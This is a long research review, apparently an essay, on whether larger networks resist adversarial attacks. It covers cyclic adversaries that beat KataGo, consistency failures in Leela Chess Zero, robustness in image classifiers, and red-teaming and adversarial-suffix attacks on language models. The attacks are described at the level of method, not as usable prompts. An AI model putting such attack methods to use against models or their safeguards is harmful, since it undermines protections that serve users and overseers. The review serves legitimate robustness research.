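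After ruling out convolution as the cause, Tseng and colleagues thought self-play was a likely one, since an engine that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. But the convolutional network of Ju and colleagues learned from human games, without self-play, and lost 70 per cent of the time from ring positions. It may have lost some of those games because it was a weaker player. Still, human games contain few large rings, just as self-play games do, so the result fits the explanation that networks fail at rings because they have trained on hardly any.

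The hybrid still needs to be tested against a new adversary trained to beat it. Ju and colleagues have released their code and models, and the fine-tuning run that broke the transformer took about 400 GPU-days, so a small laboratory could run the test. If the hybrid withstood an adversary with that much training, it would be the first good evidence that a network of around ten million parameters can handle rings in general, and it would seriously weaken the capacity reading.

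## Larger engines: Go networks since 2024 and chess networks

The Go networks in those experiments had between 8 and 30 million parameters. KataGo's networks have since grown to roughly 235 million, and chess engines have grown too. These larger engines are available for testing, but nearly everything published about them concerns how well they play.

### KataGo's networks after May 2024

On 2 May 2024, KataGo's developers added the first b28c512 network to the project's public training run. It ran more slowly than the earlier b18 networks, but the developers expected it to be stronger even with equal thinking time. They thought it was by far the strongest network yet when compared at the same number of visits.

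Much of the later growth came from outside the project. In March 2026 the contributor hzy, supported by the company ZhiziGo, released a b28 network retrained mostly on KataGo's public games with a new optimizer (the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its parameters). In April the two supplied b40c768nbt, which the developers describe only as "very strong". Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July, was the first that could run transformers, which the developers rate as stronger and more efficient than every earlier network. In late August they began switching self-play to transformers. Three weeks later they reported that training problems were probably holding the new networks back, so fixing those problems may make KataGo stronger without making it larger.

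The table sets these networks beside three that researchers have attacked with cyclic adversaries. Wang and colleagues attacked the first two, and Tseng and colleagues attacked the third. The figure for b60c320 is an estimate from its shape.

| Network | Date | Parameters | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| b40c256 | June 2022 | 46.6 million | 97% |
| b60c320 | May 2023 | about 110 million | 47% |
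| b18c384nbt | May 2024 | 26.4 million | 75% |
| b28c512nbt | from May 2024 | about 73 million | no published attack |
| b40c768nbt | April 2026 | about 235 million | no published attack |
| tf3-b11c768 | from August 2026 | 78 million or more | no published attack |

These win rates do not isolate the effect of network size, because the networks' adversarial training and the attacks both differ from row to row. Of the three networks under attack, the largest, b60, lost least often, but it had received five months of adversarial training and b40 had received none. The b18 network had received 17 months and still lost more often than b60, but it faced an adversary with further training.

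### What the strength ratings measure

KataGo's developers rate their networks from more than two million games, which provide nearly all the available information about the relative strength of the newest networks. The games give both sides equal visits, which favours large networks because each of their visits takes more computation. The developers suggest that doubling a network's speed is worth roughly 150 to 250 Elo points. A network that takes twice as long per visit and gains 200 points at equal visits may therefore gain nothing at equal time.

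The choice of opponents matters more for the size objection. Networks in the rating pool play only other KataGo networks. The developers mix many of them to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, which is sensible for measuring ordinary strength. But the pool contains no adversaries that beat KataGo and lose to amateurs, though these also produce rock-paper-scissors effects. A network's rating could therefore rise by hundreds of points while the network remained as easy to exploit as before.

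Users' reports have the same limit. AI Sensei, a company that sells computer analysis of Go games, moved its servers to the strongest transformer network. Its *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is mildly encouraging, because a cyclic attack produces a complicated fight. But the company was describing its customers' ordinary games, which hardly ever contain large rings, and it has a commercial interest in reporting improvements.

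### Wu on rings

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says the weakness is still unsolved as a research problem. He says that adding ring positions to the training data by hand "mostly works okay" and that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that some configurations still defeat it. He was speaking of KataGo in general, so his remarks don't show whether the larger networks do better.

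Wu also describes a second reason that an engine's habits fail on ring-shaped groups. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses, and a group with two real eyes cannot be captured. Players judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more, the eye is usually false, because the opponent can eventually cut off and threaten some of the stones around it. In a ring-shaped group, those stones may also be connected around the other side of the ring, so the group can live with two eyes that both look false, a shape that players call a two-headed dragon. Beginners get this wrong too, but Wu notes that people usually pick up the idea soon after someone explains it, whereas a network extrapolates from ordinary groups.

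He doubts that more examples can close every gap, because ring fights vary in so many ways at once: the number of liberties on each side, the size of the eyes, the shared liberties, and whether a third or fourth group joins in. If, hypothetically, ring positions differed in ten respects, with three possibilities for each, there would be 59,049 kinds. A network that judged 99.9 per cent of them correctly would still fail on about 59, any one of which would be enough for an attacker.

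Wu's explanation fits the learning reading of the objection better than the capacity reading. He attributes the failures to rare shapes and poor generalisation, and does not suggest that KataGo's networks are too small to represent the right rule. He also does not rule out in the interview that larger networks would generalise better.

Wu's work on small boards is evidence about networks that are large relative to their task. When he used KataGo to study openings on a 9 by 9 board, which has less than a quarter of the points of a full board, its assessments kept changing. He then trained one of the project's networks for several more months on that board alone, including many positions it had misjudged. It improved a lot, but many side lines still get win estimates of around 70 per cent, where a solved position would be an exact win, loss or draw. So a network built for the full board still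 left many positions unresolved after months of training on a much smaller one. These positions are close, though, and uncertainty about them is much less serious than KataGo's misplaced confidence in its rings.

### The test that nobody has published

Tseng and colleagues knew about the b28 networks when they ran their last attack on KataGo, in 2024. They chose a b18 network because running the larger ones would have meant merging a new version of KataGo into their modified copy, which supports the adversary's special search. The omission of the b28 networks is therefore not evidence of how robust they are.

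No one appears to have published an attack on b28c512nbt, b40c768nbt or the new transformers since. The published record therefore appears to lack the most obvious test of the size objection in Go, which is a new adversary against a much larger KataGo network.

Playing the old adversaries against the new networks would take little compute, but it wouldn't prove much about the effect of size. After Wu added positions from one cyclic adversary to the training data in February 2024, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 per cent against the December 2023 network to 3 per cent against the May 2024 one. Both networks had the same architecture and number of parameters, so size can't explain the drop. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic adversary for another 293 GPU-days, and it won 75 per cent of its games against the May network.

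A proper attack on b40c768nbt would take more computation. The network has about nine times as many parameters as the b18 network and the same block design, so each evaluation should take about nine times as much computation. Most of the computation in training an adversary goes into running the victim's network. Training on the same number of games would therefore take about 2,600 GPU-days instead of 293, even if the larger network were no harder to fool. By the same reasoning, self-play with the larger network takes about nine times as much computation per game, so the ratio of the attack's computation to the victim's training computation might not change. An experimenter should count the adversary's training games as well as its GPU-days, because otherwise the extra computation needed to run a larger network will look like robustness.

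The released networks also differ in optimizer, architecture and the share of training games that start from ring positions, which Wu had raised to a few tenths of a per cent by 2023. A cleaner experiment would train several networks of one design on the same archive of games. Generating the games takes most of the computation, and that is already done. ZhiziGo and hzy have shown that outsiders can train strong networks largely on the public games. On the assumptions used earlier to convert GPU-days into operations, the learning steps alone would take about 230 V100 GPU-days for a network the size of b40c256 and about 1,200 for one the size of b40c768nbt. A university laboratory could manage that much computation, especially on newer processors.

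Even this experiment would cover a narrow range of sizes, since b40c768nbt is only nine times as large as b18c384nbt. A clear fall in the adversary's win rate over that range would be the first direct evidence for the trend reading in Go. A flat result would count against that reading, but it would not rule out a threshold at a hundred billion parameters.

### Shin Jin-seo's handicap match

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won the July 2026 match against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, puts the handicap at about 18 points. Shin chose it himself, reasoning that humans cannot beat the engine in an even game and that three stones would favour him.

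| Game | Result | Moves | Points KataGo gained on the handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KataGo won, 28.8 points ahead when Shin resigned | 245 | about 47 |
| 2 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 | about 14 |
| 3 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | about 7 |

The last column shows how far KataGo moved the score in total from the estimated starting score. KataGo outplayed Shin in all three games, but two ended before it could make up its starting deficit, so it lost them.

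The games were ordinary Go of a very high standard. In the first, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to a corner. Shin thought it cost KataGo about a point, but it made a month of his preparation useless, and KataGo took the lead for the first time around move 103. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that in the second game Shin played through a standard corner sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake. That settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. At move 102 he cut a large white group in two and won the fight that followed. In the third game he concentrated on territory, and according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), his chances never fell below 95 per cent in computer analysis.

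The computer estimate in Shin's third game is the clearest sign that he was not using an exploit. It favoured him from the first move, and he won, whereas during a cyclic attack KataGo's estimate favours KataGo. The handicaps also suggest this. With the cyclic attack, one of Wang's co-authors could give a KataGo bot nine stones and still win, while Shin, the best player in the world, needed to receive two.

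An exploit also works reliably, but Shin said that he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Three games are too few to measure the gap between them, and before the match some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones.

Shin did point to one weakness, that KataGo takes no desperate risks when it is behind. This is probably because self-play teaches an engine to expect replies as good as its own, and a gamble usually fails against such replies. A human giving a handicap would set traps and wait for an error. KataGo may have lost a game because of this habit, but only an opponent good enough to hold an 18-point lead against it for more than 200 moves could benefit. The match is evidence about how far a small network's ordinary strength extends, but not about whether a larger network would be harder to exploit.

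### Contradictions in chess

Leela Chess Zero has also grown. According to the *Lc0 Blog Post* on its transformers, its developers made BT4 by doubling the size of its predecessor, but they had also found a change to the attention mechanism that made a network play as strongly as one 50 per cent larger, though it slowed it by 10 per cent. Monroe and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that their transformer design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's playing strength and led to tournament victories over Stockfish.

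Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for failures, in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Nobody can reliably grade the moves of an engine that plays better than every human, so they searched for pairs of evaluations that cannot both be right. They ran four kinds of check on Leela:

- If a player has only one legal move, the position should be worth the same before and after that move.
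- If the engine plays the move it recommends, its evaluation should hardly change.
- If the colours are swapped and the board is flipped to match, the player to move should have the same chances.
- If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing, because the other pieces move the same way in every direction.

Leela passed the consistency checks on the great majority of positions. On a small share it was badly inconsistent, and in some cases it gave opposite evaluations of the same position in different orientations. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly altered positions and kept those with the largest inconsistencies, found such cases much more often than random sampling did. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela search longer, serious inconsistencies became rarer but did not disappear.

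A contradiction proves that at least one evaluation is wrong, so it can reveal errors without a stronger judge. Finding an error this way is not enough to beat the engine, because an opponent cannot rotate the board during a game. To exploit the error, an attacker would have to steer the game into the misjudged position, and the engine would have to keep misjudging it as the game continued. The cyclic attack in Go meets both conditions, but the consistency checks do not test for either.

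Fluri and colleagues varied the amount of search but did not compare networks of different sizes, so their results do not directly test the size objection. Longer search can correct an isolated misjudgement without changing what the network has learned. Extra parameters might reduce the contradictions faster than search does, or hardly at all. There appears to be no published controlled comparison of chess networks by size that measures contradictions or successful attacks.

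In a controlled comparison of ordinary skill, *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss et al., 2024) trained transformers of 9, 136 and 270 million parameters on about 15 billion examples, made by having Stockfish evaluate moves from ten million online games. The networks choose moves without looking ahead. Strength rose with size, and the largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. Over the thirtyfold increase in parameters, the share of chess puzzles that the networks got wrong fell by more than half. Errors on ordinary tactical problems in chess therefore shrink with size, as the trend reading predicts, but nobody had chosen these puzzles to fool these particular networks.

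Adding parameters could not have fixed one failure in that study, because the networks' input lacked the necessary information. A chess game can be drawn when the same position occurs three times, but the networks received only the current position. A network could therefore repeat moves in a winning position and allow a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a separate check for repetitions to address this.

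Ruoss and colleagues have released all three networks, so a researcher could run the consistency checks on them directly. This would take much less compute than training an adversary, and because the networks do not search, any change in the rate of contradictions would come from the networks. The comparison would also avoid the main confound in the Go figures, since the three networks share their training data and general design.

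## Image classifiers, where size does buy some robustness

Researchers have run controlled attacks on image classifiers of different sizes, and larger networks generally held up better. Comparable experiments are missing for Go and chess. A theorem also gives a reason to expect larger networks to be more robust. These experiments and the theorem are the best support for the size objection.

An image classifier names what a picture shows. Since 2013 researchers have known that changes too small for people to notice can make a classifier name the wrong thing. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each pixel's colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8. The attacker uses the network's parameters to work out whether to raise or lower each value, changes it slightly, and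 repeats. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly after the attack. In the usual form of adversarial training, the trainer attacks the current network in this way on every image and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly.

### The law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that a network that fits noisy data can be smooth only if it is large. Smoothness is measured by the Lipschitz constant, here called sensitivity, which is the largest ratio between the change in the network's output and the change in its input, over all pairs of inputs. If a network's sensitivity is low, a small change to a picture can't change its output much. A network with p parameters that fits n noisy examples of d numbers each must have a sensitivity at least on the order of √(nd/p).

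In outline, the proof uses the fact that a smooth function on high-dimensional data takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is unlikely to match a random label. A function with sensitivity L matches n random labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

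With a million examples of a thousand numbers each, nd is a billion. A network with a million parameters has just enough to fit the examples, and by the formula its sensitivity is at least about 32. If the inputs have a length of about 1 and the labels are −1 and 1, then for some input, a change of 1/32 of its length moves the output halfway from one label to the other. The minimum sensitivity falls to about 3 with 100 million parameters and to 1 with a billion. Fitting the examples smoothly therefore takes about d times as many parameters as just fitting them.

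The theorem has three main assumptions:

- A small change in the parameters makes only a small change in the output, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant on most of the data, or are a mixture of groups that do.
- The labels are partly random, and the network fits them more closely than anyone could without memorising some of the randomness.

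Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a version of the law without the second assumption. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers data in which each example depends on the one before, which is closer to the positions in a Go game than independent examples are.

The same 2026 work gives the small constants that the short formula leaves out. The guaranteed minimum is at most about 1/512 of √(nd/p) for simple kinds of data, and a logarithmic factor reduces it further. In the example above, the million-parameter network's minimum falls from 32 to at most 0.06, which would be harmless. The law is therefore good evidence for how the minimum changes with size, but not for the size at which a real network becomes safe.

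The law of robustness also gives only a necessary condition. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are enough for some smooth function to fit the data, by constructing one that stores every example, but training isn't guaranteed to find such a function. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) studies two simplified kinds of network whose training results can be calculated. In the first, only the last layer learns and the earlier one stays random. With most common activation functions (the non-linear step between layers), its sensitivity grows with the amount of data however many parameters it has. The second approximates a two-layer network that stays close to its starting point, and with a symmetric activation function it becomes as smooth as the law permits. So two networks can have the same number of parameters, well above the law's minimum,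 and only one of them will be robust.

### How large a robust network would have to be

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real data in a passage they call "highly speculative". They used MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. In earlier experiments on it, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks jumped from roughly 10 to 90 per cent at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at about 3 million. Digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels would allow, so Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension of 15 to 150. By the law, a robust network would then need one to ten million parameters, which is the right order of magnitude.

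For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they estimated that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had between 100 million and a billion, which would explain why nobody had built a robust ImageNet classifier. The estimate is also close to the 2023 forum guess of the threshold for Go.

The ImageNet estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke assumed a couple of thousand, but they also cite a measurement of about 40, while warning that it may not be the right quantity for their theorem. With 14 million images and a dimension of 40, the requirement falls to 560 million parameters, which some of those networks already had. Calculating a threshold for Go from this law would require the effective dimension of Go positions, which nobody knows.

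### Larger classifiers under attack

In one of the first large experiments, *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) trained networks of increasing depth on ImageNet against an attack that could change each colour value by up to 16. The attack searched for damaging changes for 30 steps in training and 2,000 in testing. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while the same increase in depth with ordinary training raised accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.5. Robustness was still improving at 638 layers, after ordinary accuracy had levelled off. This fits the defender's claim that robustness takes more parameters than ordinary skill.

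A larger network may also need to be trained against a stronger attack before the extra size helps. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the largest transformer was less accurate than the medium-sized one under a strong attack on ImageNet. It overtook the medium one, reaching 47.6 per cent accuracy, only after the researchers trained it against a two-step attack.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10, with 36 to 266 million parameters. They also varied the length of training, the strength of the training attack and the use of artificial images. The best robust accuracy at each level of computation grew as computation to the power of 0.01. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in computation would raise a network's robust accuracy from 60 per cent to about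 64. Their best network reached 60.14 per cent, and they could not reproduce a published result of 63.58 per cent with the same recipe, so that rate may partly reflect their set-up. They added at most a million artificial images, which later work suggests was too few.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used far more data. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million artificial images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula in which one part of the error shrinks as the network grows, another shrinks as the data grows, and a third never goes away. They used it to divide a given amount of computation between network size and data. The resulting network, with 79 million parameters, reached 71.59 per cent, about a point better than the previous record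 holder, which took the same computation to train but had 267 million parameters, too many for its data. Their best result, 73.71 per cent, came from a larger network and 500 million images.

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited artificial images as good as real ones. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, roughly 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. This is a long extrapolation from experiments that used about 10^22 operations in total.

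Part of the ceiling on robustness comes from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network, and they misjudged many of them too. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, they would average about 90 per cent on the full test. In 727 of the images, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, and some clearly showed a different animal or vehicle. Without those 727, the network scores 79.5 per cent and the people about 96.5, which still leaves a gap of 17 points. The comparison is limited, because only three people took part and the attack was designed to fool the network, not them.

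By 2025 the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was around 75 per cent, up from 44 per cent in 2018. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 74.97 per cent with a large transformer. They also varied size, training time and data separately, as Xie and Yuille had done with size and training recipe, so readers can compare the effect of each.

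| Study | Change | Gain in robust accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and Yuille | 338 layers instead of 152 | 2.4 |
| Xie and Yuille | training only on attacked images, without ordinary ones | 18.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | roughly three times as many parameters | 0.9 |
| Wu and colleagues | three times as many passes through the data | 1.2 |
| Wu and colleagues | nine-tenths artificial images instead of none | 16.9 |

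The two studies used different images and attacks, so only gains within the same study can be compared. In both, the largest gain came from changing the training data. The large transformer reached its top score only with five times as many passes through the data as the baseline. Increasing size and training length together gained 3.7 points, more than the sum of their separate gains in the table. Size therefore helped more when the network also trained for longer, which fits the learning reading of the size objection better than the capacity reading. The figures also support the trend reading, but they show robustness rising only slowly with size.

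Even the best of these classifiers can still be exploited. If failures are independent, an attacker who can choose among ten pictures will fool a network with 75 per cent robust accuracy on at least one of them about 94 per cent of the time. Calculating the changes to ten pictures takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the network.

### Adversarial training, small changes and a known attack

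All of these gains come from experiments in which networks of every size were trained against attacks. Ordinary training does not provide the same robustness. Xie and Yuille took a network that had learned its image filters from ordinary pictures and retrained only its normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network, on attacked pictures. It classified 0 per cent of images correctly under the 2,000-step attack. Ring positions are only a tiny part of KataGo's training, while a robust classifier is usually trained on a freshly attacked version of every image. Developers train language models against hostile prompts, but rarely publish how much of the training this makes up.

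The classifiers also face an attacker who can make only tiny changes. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found evidence that this limit matters in models that take both images and text. Extra computation at answer time did little to protect a model that had received only light adversarial training. When the permitted pixel change was reduced to 16 out of 255, extra computation helped that model and also models with no adversarial training. The paper concludes that extra computation helps most when attacked inputs stay close to the training data. Cyclic attacks don't stay close, because the adversary may play any legal move and has a whole game to build its ring. An attacker can likewise send a language model any text that fits in its context window.

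Smoothness is also the wrong goal in Go. An image classifier should still recognise a cat when the picture's colours shift slightly, but one stone can decide whether a large group lives, as in the ring that Tseng and colleagues built by hand. A smooth network that gave nearly the same value to both versions of that position would be wrong about at least one of them. The law of robustness also concerns networks that memorise noise in their training data. A language model with dozens of training tokens per parameter can't memorise most of its text, and it is unclear how far a Go network memorises the results of individual games. The law therefore gives little direct reason to think that either kind of system needs to be larger.

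The third condition is that the defender knows the attack. On CIFAR-10, an attack may change each colour value by at most 8, so the permitted attacks are defined in advance and the trainer can search for the worst one with the same method as the tester. KataGo's developers could train on the ring positions they knew about, but new adversaries found others. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) describes progress as slow even on the "toy" problem of small changes to images, and argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate. A general-purpose model has no single task to secure, so its developer has no complete list of inputs to train on.

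## Language models from 8 million to 12 billion parameters under attack

In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI gave language models of many sizes the same narrow task and attacked them all in the same way. A 2025 revision added a second family of models. Two members of the team, Tom Tseng and Adam Gleave, had also worked on the attacks on KataGo.

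The smallest network in the first family has 7.6 million parameters, slightly fewer than the four-layer transformer that Tseng's Go engine started with. The largest has 11.6 billion, about a quarter as many as Mistral Large 4 uses for one token. The sizes in this family differ by a factor of about 1,500, compared with 3.7 in Tseng's Go experiment. That range covers most of the size gap between game engines and frontier models that the objection depends on.

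### Human attackers in 2022

An earlier test at Anthropic had used people as the attackers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 people to talk to models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and try to get harmful replies out of them. The attackers made 38,961 attempts and rated their own success from 0 to 4. Each size came in four versions:

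- a plain language model;
- the same model with a prompt full of examples of good conduct;
- a version that wrote sixteen replies and kept the least harmful, as judged by a second model that had learned people's preferences;
- a version trained to maximise that second model's scores, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Only the RLHF version became harder to attack as it grew, as measured by the preference model's score for the worst reply in each conversation. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version.

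The first measure is less trustworthy because RLHF had trained these models to score well with a preference model, so the training partly guarantees a good score from such a model. The preference model also grew with the model it trained, so the largest RLHF model was trained with the best preference model as well as having the most parameters. The human ratings are less reliable because people often disagreed about what counted as success. When three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, agreement was 0.32 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

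The version that chose among sixteen replies was the hardest to attack at every size, though often because it gave evasive answers. A 2.7-billion-parameter model with that defence was harder to attack than a plain model twenty times as large. Ganguli and colleagues' results suggest that size alone gives little protection and that size combined with safety training may give more. Howe and colleagues tested both conditions on tasks where nobody has to judge whether an attack worked.

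### Two model families and six tasks

Most of the experiments use Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens with the same procedure, so size is almost the only difference between them. The data per parameter therefore falls as the models grow, from about 21,000 tokens in the smallest to 25 in the largest. The second family is Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues estimate that the Qwen2.5 models were each trained on 10 to 18 trillion tokens, more than 30 times as much text as Pythia.

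A language model normally ends in a layer that scores every possible next token. Howe and colleagues replaced this layer with one that chooses between two labels, so a Pythia model with 14 million parameters becomes a classifier with 7.6 million. They then fine-tuned each classifier on up to 20,000 examples from one of six tasks. The table gives the results for Pythia models with no training against attacks. Its third column gives the number of steps in the attacker's search for each text.

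| Task | What the model decides | Attack steps | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | whether a film review is positive | 10 | much harder to attack |
| Spam | whether an email is spam | 10 | harder overall, but easier over part of the range |
| PasswordMatch | whether two passwords are the same | 10 | somewhat harder |
| Helpful | which of two assistant conversations is more helpful | 2 | somewhat harder |
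| Harmless | which of two assistant conversations is more harmless | 2 | somewhat harder |
| WordLength | which of two words is longer | 2 | no clear effect |

Each attack searches automatically for a short string of tokens that changes the model's answer when added to the text. The search methods range from random guessing to one guided by the model's parameters.

The attack success rate here is the share of texts that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. It excludes texts the model got wrong without an attack, which matters for Helpful and Harmless, where no model reached 75 per cent accuracy even before the attack. The added string must leave the right answer unchanged. PasswordMatch and WordLength are designed so that it always does, and the team checked a sample of the other texts by hand. The measure is therefore cleaner than robust accuracy on CIFAR-10,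 where some attacks altered the image so much that the original label no longer fitted.

### Larger models without safety training

The film reviews are the best evidence that size helps. The strongest attack fooled the smallest Pythia classifier on nearly 100 per cent of reviews and the largest on fewer than 20 per cent. If those rates were 99 and 15 per cent, the attacker's odds of success fell from 99 to 1 to about 0.18 to 1, or about sevenfold for every tenfold increase in parameters. The trend reading predicts this kind of steady improvement.

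On spam detection, the attack's success rate fell less regularly as models grew. In a 2024 talk on the results, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave said it fell from roughly 90 to 10 per cent over the whole range of sizes, and called this a weak effect for a thousandfold increase. Within that range, the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million, which is 54 times smaller, so a test of only those two sizes would have suggested that larger spam filters are easier to fool.

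On WordLength, size made no difference. WordLength and PasswordMatch are the two tasks with an exact rule that a few lines of code could apply, and on these two, larger models did least to reduce what the attacker gained from extra computation. Counting liberties in Go also follows an exact rule. Two tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but they give no reason to expect size alone to help most where the rule is simplest to state.

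An early report on the project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), examined the irregular results. The team took copies of the Pythia models that the developers had saved during the last 3 per cent of pre-training, fine-tuned each copy in the same way, and attacked it. Copies of the same model often differed widely in how well they resisted. The choice of copy, or of random starting point for the fine-tuning, could matter more than doubling the model's size and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. The team's explanation is that training can settle on many sets of parameters that do equally well on ordinary texts, only some of which resist attack, and that size has little influence on which of these sets training reaches.

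The largest KataGo network, b40c768nbt, is about nine times as large as b18c384nbt. If Go networks vary as much from run to run as these classifiers do, attacking one network of each size could show a large difference or none by chance. A fair test would need several separately trained networks at each size.

These results also depend on how hard the attacker tried. Howe and colleagues set the number of steps separately for each task to keep the success rates from all bunching at 0 or 100 per cent. With more steps, the attack fooled nearly every model on nearly every text. The largest Pythia model's advantage on film reviews, measured at a fixed number of steps, is therefore only that it takes more steps to fool.

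### Adversarial training, round by round

Before any company releases a language model, it normally trains the model to resist misuse. Howe and colleagues used a simple version of adversarial training as a stand-in. Each round has four steps:

1. Attack the current model on 200 examples from the training set.
2. Add the results, with their correct labels, to a growing pool.
3. Train the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from the ordinary data, favouring attacked examples that are recent or that the model finds hard.
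4. Save a copy of the model for testing.

From the fourth round on, 800 of the 1,000 examples come from the pool. That is a much larger share than Tseng's 18 per cent, or than in KataGo's training, where well under 1 per cent of games start from ring positions. The attack also grows stronger during training, from 8 search steps to 64, because a fixed attack soon stops exposing mistakes the model can learn from.

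On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent for models of every size. This took far less computation than adding parameters. Adding parameters alone helped most on film reviews, where it reduced the success rate from 99 to 15 per cent. In the 2024 experiments, adversarial training that used less than 2 per cent of the pre-training computation cut a success rate from 95 to 2 per cent.

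Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach the same level, but they used more computation overall. The largest Pythia model trained for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60. Each round for the largest takes about 1,500 times as much computation, so its training took more than a hundred times as much in total.

Which measure matters depends on whether attack examples or computing power is scarce. If people have to write the attacks by hand, examples are scarce, and a larger model learns more from each one. If a computer generates them, computing power is scarce, and a smaller model takes less of it to protect.

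The small classifiers caught up once they had seen enough attacked examples, which fits the learning explanation. But that explanation also predicts that larger models gain more from each round, and they only kept the advantage they started with. At least part of their efficiency therefore comes from that initial advantage.

The results fit the capacity reading less well. The tests searched for new attacks against each finished classifier, unlike tests that pit an engine against an old adversary. A network of 7.6 million parameters, the size of a small Go engine, still resisted the new attacks on most texts. At least for tasks like spam detection, a network that small can represent the difference between a tampered text and an ordinary one. A defender of the objection can answer that recognising a string of odd tokens is easier than counting liberties around a ring. That may be true, but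 the argument then depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the number of parameters.

### Attacks that the training left out

Howe and colleagues also trained models against one attack and tested them against others. The protection held at every model size against a stronger version of the same attack that used twice as many search steps. It also held against a different, weaker attack.

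In training, the added string always came at the end of the text, and size began to matter when it was moved. When the string was placed nine-tenths of the way through, the larger Pythia models kept most of their resistance, while the smaller ones improved slowly with further training or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model of any size reliably resisted. This last attack takes much more computation, so it was run only once per model.

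| Test | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Same attack, twice as many steps | resist | resist |
| Different, weaker search method | resist | resist |
| String near the end of the text | resist poorly | mostly resist |
| String at the beginning | fail | fail |

The third row is the best evidence in these experiments that adding parameters helps in a way that more training does not, since additional rounds against the original attack did not always close the gap. The number of parameters needed depends on the task. On spam, models with half a billion parameters could stay resistant when the string was moved, but on Harmless, a much harder task, a Qwen2.5 model of that size could not. This supports the idea that size matters relative to the task, and it means that a threshold measured on one task cannot simply be applied to another.

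The fourth row looks like the record in Go, where training that stopped one cyclic adversary did not stop the next. Howe and colleagues suggest that generalising to new kinds of attack also improves with scale, so a model larger than 12 billion parameters might withstand an attack string placed at the beginning of the input. Their data are consistent with this, but the success rate of that attack does not show at what size the improvement would start.

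The team trained models against random strings and tested them against the guided search. In July 2024, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* reported that only the larger models gained any protection from this training. In the revised paper, the small models gained more. The attack's success rate against them fell from above 95 per cent to below 75, while the larger models gained little. The team suspects that small models start out so vulnerable that even training on a crude attack helps them, whereas larger ones need examples of more sophisticated attacks. This reversal is a reason for caution about any single comparison of model sizes in this field.

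### What it costs to attack a larger model

The computation needed to run a model grows in proportion to its number of parameters, as it does for KataGo's networks, so a larger model takes more computation to attack even if it is no more robust.

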